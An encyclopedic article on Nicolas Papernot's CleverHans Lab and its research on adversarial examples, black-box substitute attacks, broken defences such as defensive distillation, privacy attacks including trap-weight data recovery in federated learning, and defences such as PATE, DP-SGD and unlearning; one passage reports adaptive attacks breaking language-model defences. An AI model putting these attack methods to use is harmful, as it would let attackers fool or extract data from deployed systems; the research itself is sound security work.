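# The CleverHans Lab: Nicolas Papernot's research group on the security and privacy of machine learning

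## What is the CleverHans Lab, and what did its founder's attacks on machine learning show?

The CleverHans Lab is a research group on the security and privacy of machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Nicolas Papernot leads it at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute also in Toronto. Its members study how attackers can fool machine learning systems, what these systems reveal about their training data, and how an outsider could check a developer's claims about a model.

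Papernot came to the subject from computer security. According to the Vector Institute's *Nicolas Papernot* page, he earned a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University with Patrick McDaniel, spent a year at Google Brain, which was then one of Google's AI research teams, and in 2019 received a research chair from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. His first students in Toronto started that autumn. He is now an associate professor with posts in engineering, computer science and law, and the CleverHans Lab also lists him as co-director of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program at CIFAR. He still works part of the time at Google DeepMind, according to the University of Toronto.

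The CleverHans Lab says its mission is to advance the security and privacy of machine learning, because society "must be able to trust and hold to account" these systems. Its current and past sponsors include Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, the Sloan Foundation, Canada's research council NSERC, and the defence agencies DARPA and DRDC. Papernot began with doctored images, while the newest work on the lab's front page is about computer worms driven by AI agents.

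The lab's name comes from Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions but had only learned to read the faces and posture of the people asking. He failed when he could not see them. The music researcher Bob Sturm used the story in a talk about algorithms, and Goodfellow and Papernot borrowed it to name a software library they created together. Goodfellow (2018) explained in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that a model, like the horse, can get the right answer for the wrong reason, and that a carefully chosen input exposes this.

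The library and the three papers that established Papernot's reputation came before the lab. He wrote the papers as a doctoral student at Penn State, with McDaniel and with co-authors at the University of Wisconsin, the US Army Research Laboratory and elsewhere.

### Models, gradients and attackers

A model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. An image classifier, for example, takes in the brightness of each pixel and produces a probability for each possible class. A training program sets the parameters by feeding the model labelled examples, measuring its error, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient gives that direction and the rate at which the error changes.

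An attacker can turn the same calculation around. Instead of holding the image fixed and asking how the error changes with the parameters, the attacker holds the parameters fixed and asks how the output changes with each pixel. The answer shows where a small change will do the most damage. The product is an adversarial example: an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately, so that the model gets it wrong while a person would not. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such inputs for neural networks in 2013. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then found a very cheap way of making them, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel at once by the same small amount ε, each in whichever direction raises the model's error J:

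x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues showed the effect on a network small enough that its output can be plotted over its whole input range. They trained it to compute the logical AND of two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. Given 1 and 0.37, the network produced 0.11, which correctly rounds to 0. Given 1 and 0.43, it produced 0.95, even though 0.43 also rounds to 0 and the correct answer was still 0. Elsewhere in the input range, changes of that size barely changed the output, and an attacker could use the gradient to identify which regions to ignore.

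The same paper set out that a security claim about a model has to specify a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Calling a model "robust" means very little without saying which attacker it is robust against. The attackers' goals in the paper range from lowering the model's confidence to making it assign one particular input to one particular wrong class. The strongest attacker has the training data and the complete network, while weaker ones can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or only collect pairs of inputs and outputs that they did not choose.

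### Choosing which pixels to change

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel, whereas Papernot's 2015 attack changes a few pixels by a lot. His attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters but not its training data.

The attack first computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how each output of the network responds to each input pixel. Suppose the attacker wants a handwritten 0 read as a 7. For each pixel, let *a* be the rate at which the score for 7 rises as the pixel gets brighter, and *b* the combined rate for all the other digits. A pixel is useful if *a* is positive and *b* is negative, and its score is then *a* × |*b*|. All other pixels score zero. These scores form the adversarial saliency map.

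In practice very few single pixels pass that test, so the attack looks for pairs. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.1, and fails because it slightly helps the other classes. The other has *a* = −0.5 and *b* = −6, and fails because it slightly hurts the target. Together they have *a* = 4.5 and *b* = −5.9, and pass easily. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, removes both pixels from the search, recomputes the table and repeats. It stops when the network classifies the image as the target digit or when it reaches the limit of 112 changed pixels.

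Papernot and his coauthors tested this attack on a standard digit-reading network and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels square. They tried to turn each of 30,000 images into each of the nine other digits, and 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded. A successful attempt changed an average of about 32 of the 784 pixels (4.02%) and took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

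An adversarial example must also remain recognizable to people, so the researchers tested theirs on 349 participants recruited online, which was unusual at the time. Participants correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits and 90% of digits with up to about 14% of their pixels altered. Beyond that threshold, the figure dropped to 71%. The altered images therefore remained legible, though the speckles were plainly visible and made people somewhat less accurate too.

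The attack also scales badly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, could not run it on ImageNet, a benchmark of large photographs, because comparing every pair of values would take about 2³⁶ operations at each step. The attack's lasting contribution was to show that an attacker could aim for any chosen wrong answer while changing very few values. This matters for inputs such as program files, where an attacker cannot change every value slightly.

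### Attacking a model from the outside

Few real attackers have a company's model parameters, so the obvious response to the 2015 result was for firms to keep their models on their own servers and show customers only the answers. Papernot, Jha, Goodfellow (then at OpenAI) and colleagues tested this defence in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Their attacker can submit inputs and see the label the model returns, but not a probability, and has no large set of labelled data.

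The attack rests on transferability. Szegedy's group had already noticed that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another model trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore build a stand-in, or substitute, for the hidden model, study the substitute's gradients at leisure, and send the resulting images to the real target. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect a small starting set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
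2. Query the target for the label of each.
3. Train a substitute on those labels.
4. Use the substitute's gradients to make new inputs in the directions where its answer is changing fastest, and return to step 2.

Step 4 keeps the number of queries low enough for the attack to be practical. Papernot and his coauthors first tried querying the target with random noise, but the substitute learned nothing useful. They then took each existing input x and added a new one, x′ = x + λ · sign(∇F(x)), where F is the substitute's output for the label that the target had returned and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The target's labels for these new points help locate its boundaries between classes. Each round doubles the data, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

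Papernot and his coauthors also attacked a model they could not inspect. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for its customers automatically. After 36 hours, it returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy and no further details. Their substitute model, grown from 150 test images, was only 81.20% accurate, but MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made with it. Another substitute, grown from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, was only 67.00% accurate, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. A substitute can therefore be inaccurate and still work for an attack, as long as it fails on the same adversarial examples as the target.

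They repeated the attack on Amazon's and Google's prediction services, this time using either a neural network or logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, as the substitute. With 800 queries and the logistic regression substitute, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's 88.94%. For the results in the bottom row of the table, they also periodically reversed the direction of the step and expanded only a random sample of the data in later rounds.

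| Queries to the target | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

These figures come from attacks on digit classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, through their own accounts, not on products in use. They told all three companies about the attacks. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, a type already known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the perturbation was large, at 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On a traffic-sign classifier that the researchers trained on their own machine, between 64% and 69% of the examples transferred. The attacks still undermine the idea that secrecy protects a model, since the attacker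 needed only labels and a few hundred to a few thousand queries. The substitute is also a rough copy of somebody else's model, and the lab later studied such copying as a form of theft.

### A defence that hid the problem

Papernot was working on defence at the same time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a method that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had devised for compressing a large network into a smaller one. The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, turns raw scores z into probabilities. Distillation divides the scores by a constant T, the temperature:

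probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature spreads the probabilities out. Defensive distillation starts by training a teacher network at a high temperature and recording its probabilities for every training image. A badly written 7 might get the label "60% a 7, 40% a 1". The next step is to train a distilled network of the same size on those soft labels, again at the high temperature. Its temperature is set back to 1 after training.

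Hard labels push a network towards total confidence, while soft labels teach it that some 7s resemble 1s. Papernot and his colleagues therefore had a plausible reason to expect soft labels to produce a smoother function, whose output would change less when the input changed a little. They acknowledged that the argument for why this smoothness should survive the return to temperature 1 needed more formal analysis.

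At a temperature of 100, defensive distillation cut the success rate of the saliency map attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients that an attacker needs shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, and the number of test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

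That same month Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, at the University of California, Berkeley, broke the defense. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why the attack had failed against it. A network that learns with its scores divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. They measured the average total size of the scores as 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At temperature 1, scores that large drive the softmax to near-certainty, and the gradient becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The attack relied on that gradient, so it failed even though the network was still vulnerable.

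Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack in a few lines. They divided the scores by T again before computing the gradient and slightly changed the rule for picking pixels. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts against distilled networks, altering 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of attempts against an ordinary network, though they noted that the comparison was not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

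Distillation had appeared to stop 99.5% of attacks. In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change, and all three succeeded against distilled networks on 100% of images. Distillation did increase the average change the attacks needed, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 by the ordinary Euclidean measure, but raising the temperature had no effect on the size of that change.

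Papernot's own black-box paper reached the same conclusion by a different method. He and his colleagues found that distillation blocked the fast gradient sign method when they aimed it directly at the distilled network, but failed when they made the examples on an undistilled substitute. They called the general fault gradient masking, in which the defender removes the gradient signal that the attacker follows but leaves the model's errors in place. Adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data, did better if the examples were strong enough. When they trained on perturbations of 0.3, only 1.31% of substitute-made examples of that size fooled the model. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot accepted that newer attacks evade the original method and proposed a variant.

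### The CleverHans library

The distillation episode showed that a model's reported accuracy under attack can be hard to interpret. If a researcher reports that a model keeps 95% accuracy, the model may be strong or the attack may be weak, perhaps because of a bug in the researcher's own code. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) gave this as the reason for the CleverHans library in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. The library supplies tested reference versions of the main attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, the saliency map attack and Carlini and Wagner's, so that two laboratories can run the same test. Carlini became one of its main contributors.

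If fixing a bug would change a published benchmark result, the maintainers raise the major version number to warn researchers not to compare scores from before and after the fix. They also asked authors to report the version, the attack and every setting.

Shared code solves only part of the problem, however. Goodfellow told users in 2018 that benchmarking with the library would make them sure of resisting the best known attacks, but distillation had resisted the best known attacks too. Carlini and Wagner concluded that a defender must find out why an attack fails and whether a small change would make it succeed. No fixed collection of attacks can do that for the defender. The library later added an attack that needs no gradients, which helped against gradient masking in particular.

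The lab took over maintenance from Goodfellow and Papernot, and the library is now more of a historical reference than a working tool. The latest version, 4.0.0, came out in July 2021. The code last changed on 10 April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. The security company Snyk rates the library's maintenance as inactive. It is still by far the best known of the lab's 31 public code repositories. Goodfellow and Papernot also started a blog alongside the library, for ideas not yet firm enough for a journal, and it became the lab's blog.

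### Later work and influence

Papernot and his collaborators extended this research in several directions. Ensemble adversarial training, led by Florian Tramèr, trains a model on adversarial examples made against other models, and in 2018 Papernot and colleagues considered it the most effective form of adversarial training for ImageNet. With Kathrin Grosse and others, Papernot adapted the saliency map attack to malware classifiers, adding only features that left the malicious Android apps working. Work led by Sandy Huang showed that small changes to the screen image could make programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) play games far worse. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a method by Papernot and McDaniel, checks a prediction against the labels of the training examples that look most similar inside the network. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Papernot and others later found the opposite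 fault, excessive invariance, in which a model trained to ignore small changes also ignores changes that alter what the picture shows. In 2018 Papernot, McDaniel, Arunesh Sinha and Michael Wellman published a systematization of the field, organised around threat models.

Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem in 2026. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 recent defences for language models by adapting the attack to each one. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Carlini and Wagner had used much the same approach nine years earlier.

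Papernot also co-authored a separate line of attacks that came mainly from Ross Anderson's security group at the University of Cambridge. These attacks extended the threat model beyond altered pixels and wrong labels. Ilia Shumailov led the work on sponge examples, which are inputs designed to maximize the energy and time a model uses without changing its answer. Shumailov also led a study showing that an attacker can damage what a model learns by changing only the order in which it receives its training data. Nicholas Boucher led work that used invisible or look-alike characters to mislead language systems with text that looks normal to a reader.

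Much of the lab's influence now comes through the conferences Papernot helps run and the work of its former members. Papernot co-founded the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which gave the field its own venue, and co-chaired its first two editions in 2023 and 2024. He is also program co-chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, for 2026 and 2027. Among the former members Papernot lists, Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic are assistant professors at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, and Varun Chandrasekaran, who visited as a doctoral student in 2019, is an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Stephan Rabanser is a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton, and Christopher Choquette-Choo, who joined as an undergraduate, is a research scientist at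 OpenAI.

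## Can a model learn from personal data without exposing it?

Privacy attacks use a model's answers to learn about its training data, whereas adversarial examples make the model give wrong answers. The simplest privacy attack is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given record was in that data. If a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, anyone who works out that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns that the neighbour has cancer.

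### Inferring membership from labels alone

Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, and early membership inference attacks relied on the model's confidence scores. The obvious defence was to blur or withhold those scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that this does not work. Choquette-Choo and Papernot, both in Toronto, wrote the paper with co-authors at Stanford and Google.

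Their attacker sees only the predicted label. A crude attack is to guess that any record the model gets wrong was not in the training data. When half the records are members, this guess is right with probability

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

To do better, the attacker alters the record and checks whether the predicted label changes. Training tends to push the boundary between classes away from the training examples, so a record used in training usually keeps its label under larger changes. In logistic regression, a record's distance from the boundary gives the same information as the confidence score, and the researchers expected something similar in deep networks. They estimated the distance by shifting or rotating images, adding random noise, and running a label-only adversarial attack to find the nearest input with a different label.

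On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the crude guess was right 83.5% of the time, and an attack with full access to the scores was right 88.1% of the time. The boundary-distance attack reached 88.0%, or 89.2% when combined with shifted images. On the similar CIFAR-10 set, the boundary-distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the score-based one, which would cost roughly 25 cents at commercial prices.

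The researchers then attacked models protected by MemGuard, a defence that distorts the scores but leaves the label unchanged. On a dataset of Texas hospital records, MemGuard cut the score-based attack's accuracy from 84.0% to 50.0%, the same as random guessing. The label-only attack stayed at 80.3%. Choquette-Choo and his co-authors called such defences "confidence masking", after the gradient masking that had made defensive distillation look strong. Only differential privacy, explained below, and a heavy penalty on large parameters consistently reduced the leak, and both lowered the model's accuracy.

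These models were small and overfitted, meaning they did much better on their training data than on new data. The tests also measured average success, which can hide a high rate of false alarms. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) found in *Chameleon* that existing label-only attacks were ineffective when false alarms had to be rare. They needed to tamper with the training data to make such an attack work. The 2020 result is therefore strong evidence against hiding scores as a defence, but weaker evidence about how much a large, well-trained model leaks.

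### Recovering data from shared gradients

In federated learning, users keep their data on their own devices. Each device sends a gradient computed from its data to a central server, which averages the gradients and updates a shared model. Companies often present this as a way to protect privacy. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest server can recover users' data exactly.

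The attack uses the first layer of a network. A neuron there computes y = w·x + b from an input x, and passes the result on only if it is positive. When it is positive, the gradient of the error L with respect to the weights w is simply the input multiplied by a number, and the gradient with respect to b is that same number. Dividing one by the other returns the input:

x = (∂L/∂w) / (∂L/∂b)

A device normally averages its gradient over a batch of inputs, which mixes them together. But an input contributes nothing to the gradient of a neuron it doesn't activate, so if only one input in the batch activates a neuron, the server can recover that input exactly from the neuron's gradient. This happens by chance even when the server is honest. With 1,000 neurons and random weights, the researchers recovered about 22% of the ImageNet photographs in a batch of 100.

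A dishonest server can make it more common for a neuron to respond to exactly one input, because the server chooses the weights it sends out. Boenisch and her co-authors made a random half of each neuron's weights negative and the other half positive but slightly smaller in size, so most inputs leave the neuron inactive. These "trap weights" raised the share of active neurons that responded to exactly one photograph from 4.4% to 51.4%, and the share of photographs recovered to 45.7%, or 57.9% with 3,000 neurons. On film reviews, recovery rose from 25.4% to 65.4%. The trap weights for photographs look almost like ordinary random weights, and extraction takes milliseconds.

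To recover a user's data, the server has to read that user's gradient before averaging it with others. When the researchers first averaged the gradients from 20 batches of MNIST digits, recovery fell from 54% to 2%. But in ordinary federated learning the server does the averaging, so averaging protects users only if they can trust the server or combine their gradients another way.

### Differential privacy

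Both attacks work because a single record can visibly affect what the attacker sees. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on that effect. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

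Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, seeing the trained model can raise that to at most 73% if ε is 1, 88% if ε is 2, and 99.97% if ε is 8. The formal guarantee at an ε of 8 is therefore very weak, although known attacks usually fall well short of the bound.

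The privacy loss adds up each time a developer uses the data, but no later processing of the output can weaken the guarantee. The guarantee does not hide facts about the population. For example, a model that learns that smoking causes cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those whose records were not in its training data.

### PATE

In 2016 Papernot worked on a way to give this guarantee while he was at Google, before the lab existed. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, called it PATE, for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. It works as follows:

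1. Split the sensitive data into separate parts, with each person's data in only one part.
2. Train one model, called a teacher, on each part, and keep the teachers secret.
3. Give the teachers an unlabelled public input and let each vote for a class.
4. Add random noise to the vote counts and release only the class with the highest noisy count.
5. Train a new model, the student, on public inputs with these labels, and publish only the student.

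Suppose 250 teachers vote on an unclear digit, and 125 choose 7, 124 choose 1 and one chooses 9. One person's data reached only one teacher, so changing it can change only one vote. At worst, that teacher switches from 7 to 1, making the count 124 to 125. Without noise, the released label would flip. Papernot's experiments added noise that was typically about 20 votes in size. With it, the released label is 7 about 51% of the time before the switch and about 49% after, so an attacker who sees the label learns almost nothing about that person.

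Most votes have a much wider margin. On MNIST, the leading digit was ahead by more than 150 of the 250 votes on average, and noise rarely overturns a lead of that size. The teachers averaged only 83.86% accuracy because each had so little data, but the noisy vote was 93.18% accurate.

The student is necessary because each noisy vote weakens the privacy guarantee, so the public could not query the teachers forever, and because an attacker who obtained the teachers' parameters might extract their data. The student needs only a fixed number of labels from the teachers, after which anyone can query or inspect it without further loss of privacy. On MNIST, the student had 9,000 public images, only 100 of them labelled, and also learned from the unlabelled ones.

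Papernot and colleagues also reduced ε by calculating the privacy loss more carefully. When the teachers largely agree, the answer would almost certainly be the same without any one person's data, so it reveals little about that person. Assuming the worst case for every vote would have given an ε of about 5.80 for the 100 MNIST labels, while taking agreement into account gave 2.04. The lower figure depends on the private data, so publishing it can leak a little information, and the 2016 paper reported it without the noise needed to prevent this.

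Two years later, in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) worked out how to publish such a figure safely. They also switched to Gaussian noise, which produces fewer extreme values, and let the teachers decline to answer when the leading class had too few votes. Answering when the vote is close weakens privacy the most and produces the least reliable labels, so dropping those answers improved both privacy and accuracy. They then tried PATE on a much harder task, recognizing 150 printed symbols from data in which at least 10% of the labels were wrong. With 5,000 teachers, the student reached 73.2% accuracy at an ε of 0.84, compared with 82.2% for a model trained without privacy protection.

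### DP-SGD

The main alternative is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed the standard version at Google, building on earlier methods. Papernot was not an author. DP-SGD changes the training itself. At each step, the training program takes a random group of L examples and computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each one. It scales down any gradient longer than a limit C, adds Gaussian noise to the sum, and updates the model with the result:

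g̃ = (1/L) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

Clipping each example's gradient to a limit, C, caps how much that example can move the model. Added noise then hides the remaining effect, with σ setting the size of the noise relative to C. If C is too low, clipping distorts the gradient, but raising C requires more noise.

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one adds to the privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, a tighter way of adding up these losses. For one typical run of 100 passes through the data, it gave an ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method. Their MNIST model reached 90% accuracy at an ε of 0.5, 95% at 2 and 97% at 8. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 73% at an ε of 8, against about 80% without privacy. It started from layers trained on other images, which the researchers treated as public.

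| Task | Method | ε | Accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | DP-SGD, 2016 | 8 | 97% | 98.3% |
| MNIST digits | PATE, 2016 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST digits | PATE, 2018 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Street-view house numbers | PATE, 2016 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| Street-view house numbers | PATE, 2018 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |

PATE looks better in this table, but it requires public, unlabelled inputs similar to the private ones, and enough private data to train hundreds of teachers. It works with any kind of model, including ones that do not train on gradients. DP-SGD needs no public data and trains a single model on all the private data, so it suits fields such as medicine, where similar public data is scarce. PATE also assumes that the teachers are honest, which may not hold when different organisations supply them. *CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo,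 Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) combines PATE with cryptography so that organisations such as hospitals can label data for one another without revealing their data or models.

DP-SGD requires trusting whoever runs the training. A dishonest federated server could leave out the noise, and the lab later worked on cryptographic proof that a developer had added it. Papernot also helped build TensorFlow Privacy, an open-source library that Google released in 2019. It provides private versions of standard training algorithms and tools for calculating ε.

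### Leaks from choosing the settings

Developers usually train a model many times with different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust, and keep the best result. Researchers often calculated ε only for the final run. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) showed that the choice of hyperparameters can itself leak data.

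Papernot and Steinke built a small example with 40 data points and a classifier that had one setting, the penalty for misclassifying training points. Without outliers, raising the penalty only reduced accuracy. After they added eight outliers, the best penalty was around 8. Anyone who saw the chosen setting could therefore tell whether the outliers were in the data. They designed the example to show that this can happen, so it does not show how often it happens in practice.

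Making every trial run private helps, but if the developer tries a fixed number of settings m and publishes the best result, the total privacy loss can reach m times the ε of a single run. The developer can instead draw the number of runs at random, pick a random setting for each run, and publish only the best result. Uncertainty about how many runs took place gives extra protection. Kunal Talwar and Jingcheng Liu had shown that one such scheme has a total privacy loss of at most 3ε, however many runs the developer expects to make. Papernot and Steinke reduced this to 2ε by drawing the number of runs from a different distribution, and extended the analysis to DP-SGD.

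Doubling ε is still a substantial loss of privacy, and every trial requires another full training run. Koskela and Kulkarni raised both objections in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (2023), and got a better balance of privacy and accuracy by tuning on a random subset of the data.

### The cost to accuracy and fairness

The losses on digits were small, but digits are an easy case because every class has thousands of similar examples. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues tested DP-SGD on medical data, where rare cases matter most. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

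AUROC for predicting deaths in intensive care, using data from 21,877 hospital stays, fell from 0.82 to 0.60 at an ε of 3.54. AUROC for diagnosing chest X-rays fell from 0.84 to 0.49 at an ε of 0.84, even with 112,120 images. It had already fallen to 0.51 at an ε of about 174,000, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. The researchers concluded that DP-SGD was not ready for use in health care. They acknowledged that their ε values were too low because they left out the privacy loss from choosing hyperparameters.

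Clipping and noise remove the information that comes from only a few people, so they are likely to hurt minorities most. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found this in image and language models in 2019. Suriyakumar and his co-authors did not find it on four standard measures of fairness between groups, probably because the private models performed poorly for everyone. They did find that privacy changed whose data most influenced predictions, which a standard fairness audit would have missed. Without privacy, Black patients' records in the training data were the most helpful for predictions about other Black patients. With strong privacy, white patients' records became the most influential for both groups.

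The lab returned to the problem in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for enforcing fairness during private training. A developer can limit, for example, how much the rate of positive predictions may differ between groups. DP-SGD cannot handle such a limit directly because it clips each example's gradient separately, while the limit depends on all the examples in a group.

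Their algorithm, RaCO-DP, counts the model's predictions by group and class at each step and adds noise to the counts. Each person belongs to one group, and their predicted probabilities add up to 1, so one person can change the counts by no more than 1 in total. The algorithm uses the same noisy counts to check every rule and to compute each example's gradient, so the counts add to the privacy loss only once per step. The penalty for breaking a rule rises as long as the model breaks it. On four standard benchmarks, Yaghini and colleagues achieved a better combination of accuracy, fairness and privacy than the best earlier method, and they also handled 18 subgroup rules at once.

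RaCO-DP helps with unfairness that can be measured as a rate. But a model that is equally bad for everyone can satisfy many rules based on such rates, and the medical study found roughly that situation. Equal prediction rates also don't restore minority patients' influence on the model.

### Language models

Many organisations now adapt a language model without training it, by putting a few private examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's question. Membership inference can then reveal those examples through the model's answers. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), the lab applied both of its main tools to this problem. One version leaves the model unchanged and uses DP-SGD to train a prompt made of numbers instead of words. The other follows PATE. Many copies of the model each receive different private examples, and a noisy vote among them labels public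 inputs, which then serve as examples in the final prompt. This second version needs only the model's answers, so it works with commercial models.

Neither version hides what a user types from the company that runs the model. *Prεεmpt* (2025), which Papernot also co-wrote, addresses this problem. Software on the user's side labels the sensitive words by type, uses a secret key to replace them before sending the prompt, and reverses the replacement in the reply. A credit card number can become another number in the same format, because the answer rarely depends on the digits. An age or a salary may affect the answer, so the software adds noise and sends a value close to the real one.

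This protection fails if the software overlooks a sensitive word. *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions* (2024) describes an alternative that alters every word independently. The software then doesn't need to spot the sensitive words, but the prompt can become much less useful.

Private training of language models has mostly meant private fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains an existing model on a smaller dataset. Research on this continues, for example in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). But private fine-tuning does not protect the people whose data was used in the original training, where a language model sees most of its text, so calling the resulting model "private" can be misleading.

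Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. Google reported an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than for each person, so someone whose details appear in many documents gets weaker protection. VaultGemma is small by current standards and performs worse than comparable models trained without differential privacy. Google released it mainly to help other researchers narrow that gap. Differential privacy may also have drawbacks that accuracy on benchmarks doesn't measure. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) concerns a tension between protecting the training data and keeping a model from making things up.

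## Can a developer prove how a model was trained, who owns it and what it has forgotten?

Differential privacy limits how much a record can influence a model but does not eliminate that influence. People who withdraw their consent may want it removed entirely, and laws such as the EU's GDPR give them a right to have their data erased. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. A developer can always do this by retraining from scratch without the data, but that takes about as much computation as the original training.

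### Retraining only part of the system

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, made retraining cheaper with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training:

1. Split the data at random into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, sharing nothing between them.
3. Within each shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save the model's parameters before each new slice.
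4. Combine the models' predictions, for example by a vote.

To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the parameters saved before that record's slice. With 10 shards, one deletion means retraining one model out of ten. The advantage is smaller for a batch of ten random deletions, which hits 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 shards on average and so requires retraining about 65% of the models. Slicing helps less than sharding, cutting the expected work for a single deletion by a factor of at most 1.5, and it requires the developer to store all the saved parameters.

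Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. The table's third column applies the same formula to their numbers of deletions.

| Dataset | Deletions | Shards hit on average (of 20) | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
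| ImageNet (photographs) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36× | 19.45 points (top-5) |

The speed-up gets smaller further down the table, largely because the number of deletions rises. In each test the researchers deleted about 0.003% of the records, and ImageNet is the largest dataset. They found that the benefit disappears once a batch contains more than about three deletions per shard. Real requests may be much rarer. The researchers cited Google data suggesting about one record in a million, which would mean one or two deletions for all of ImageNet.

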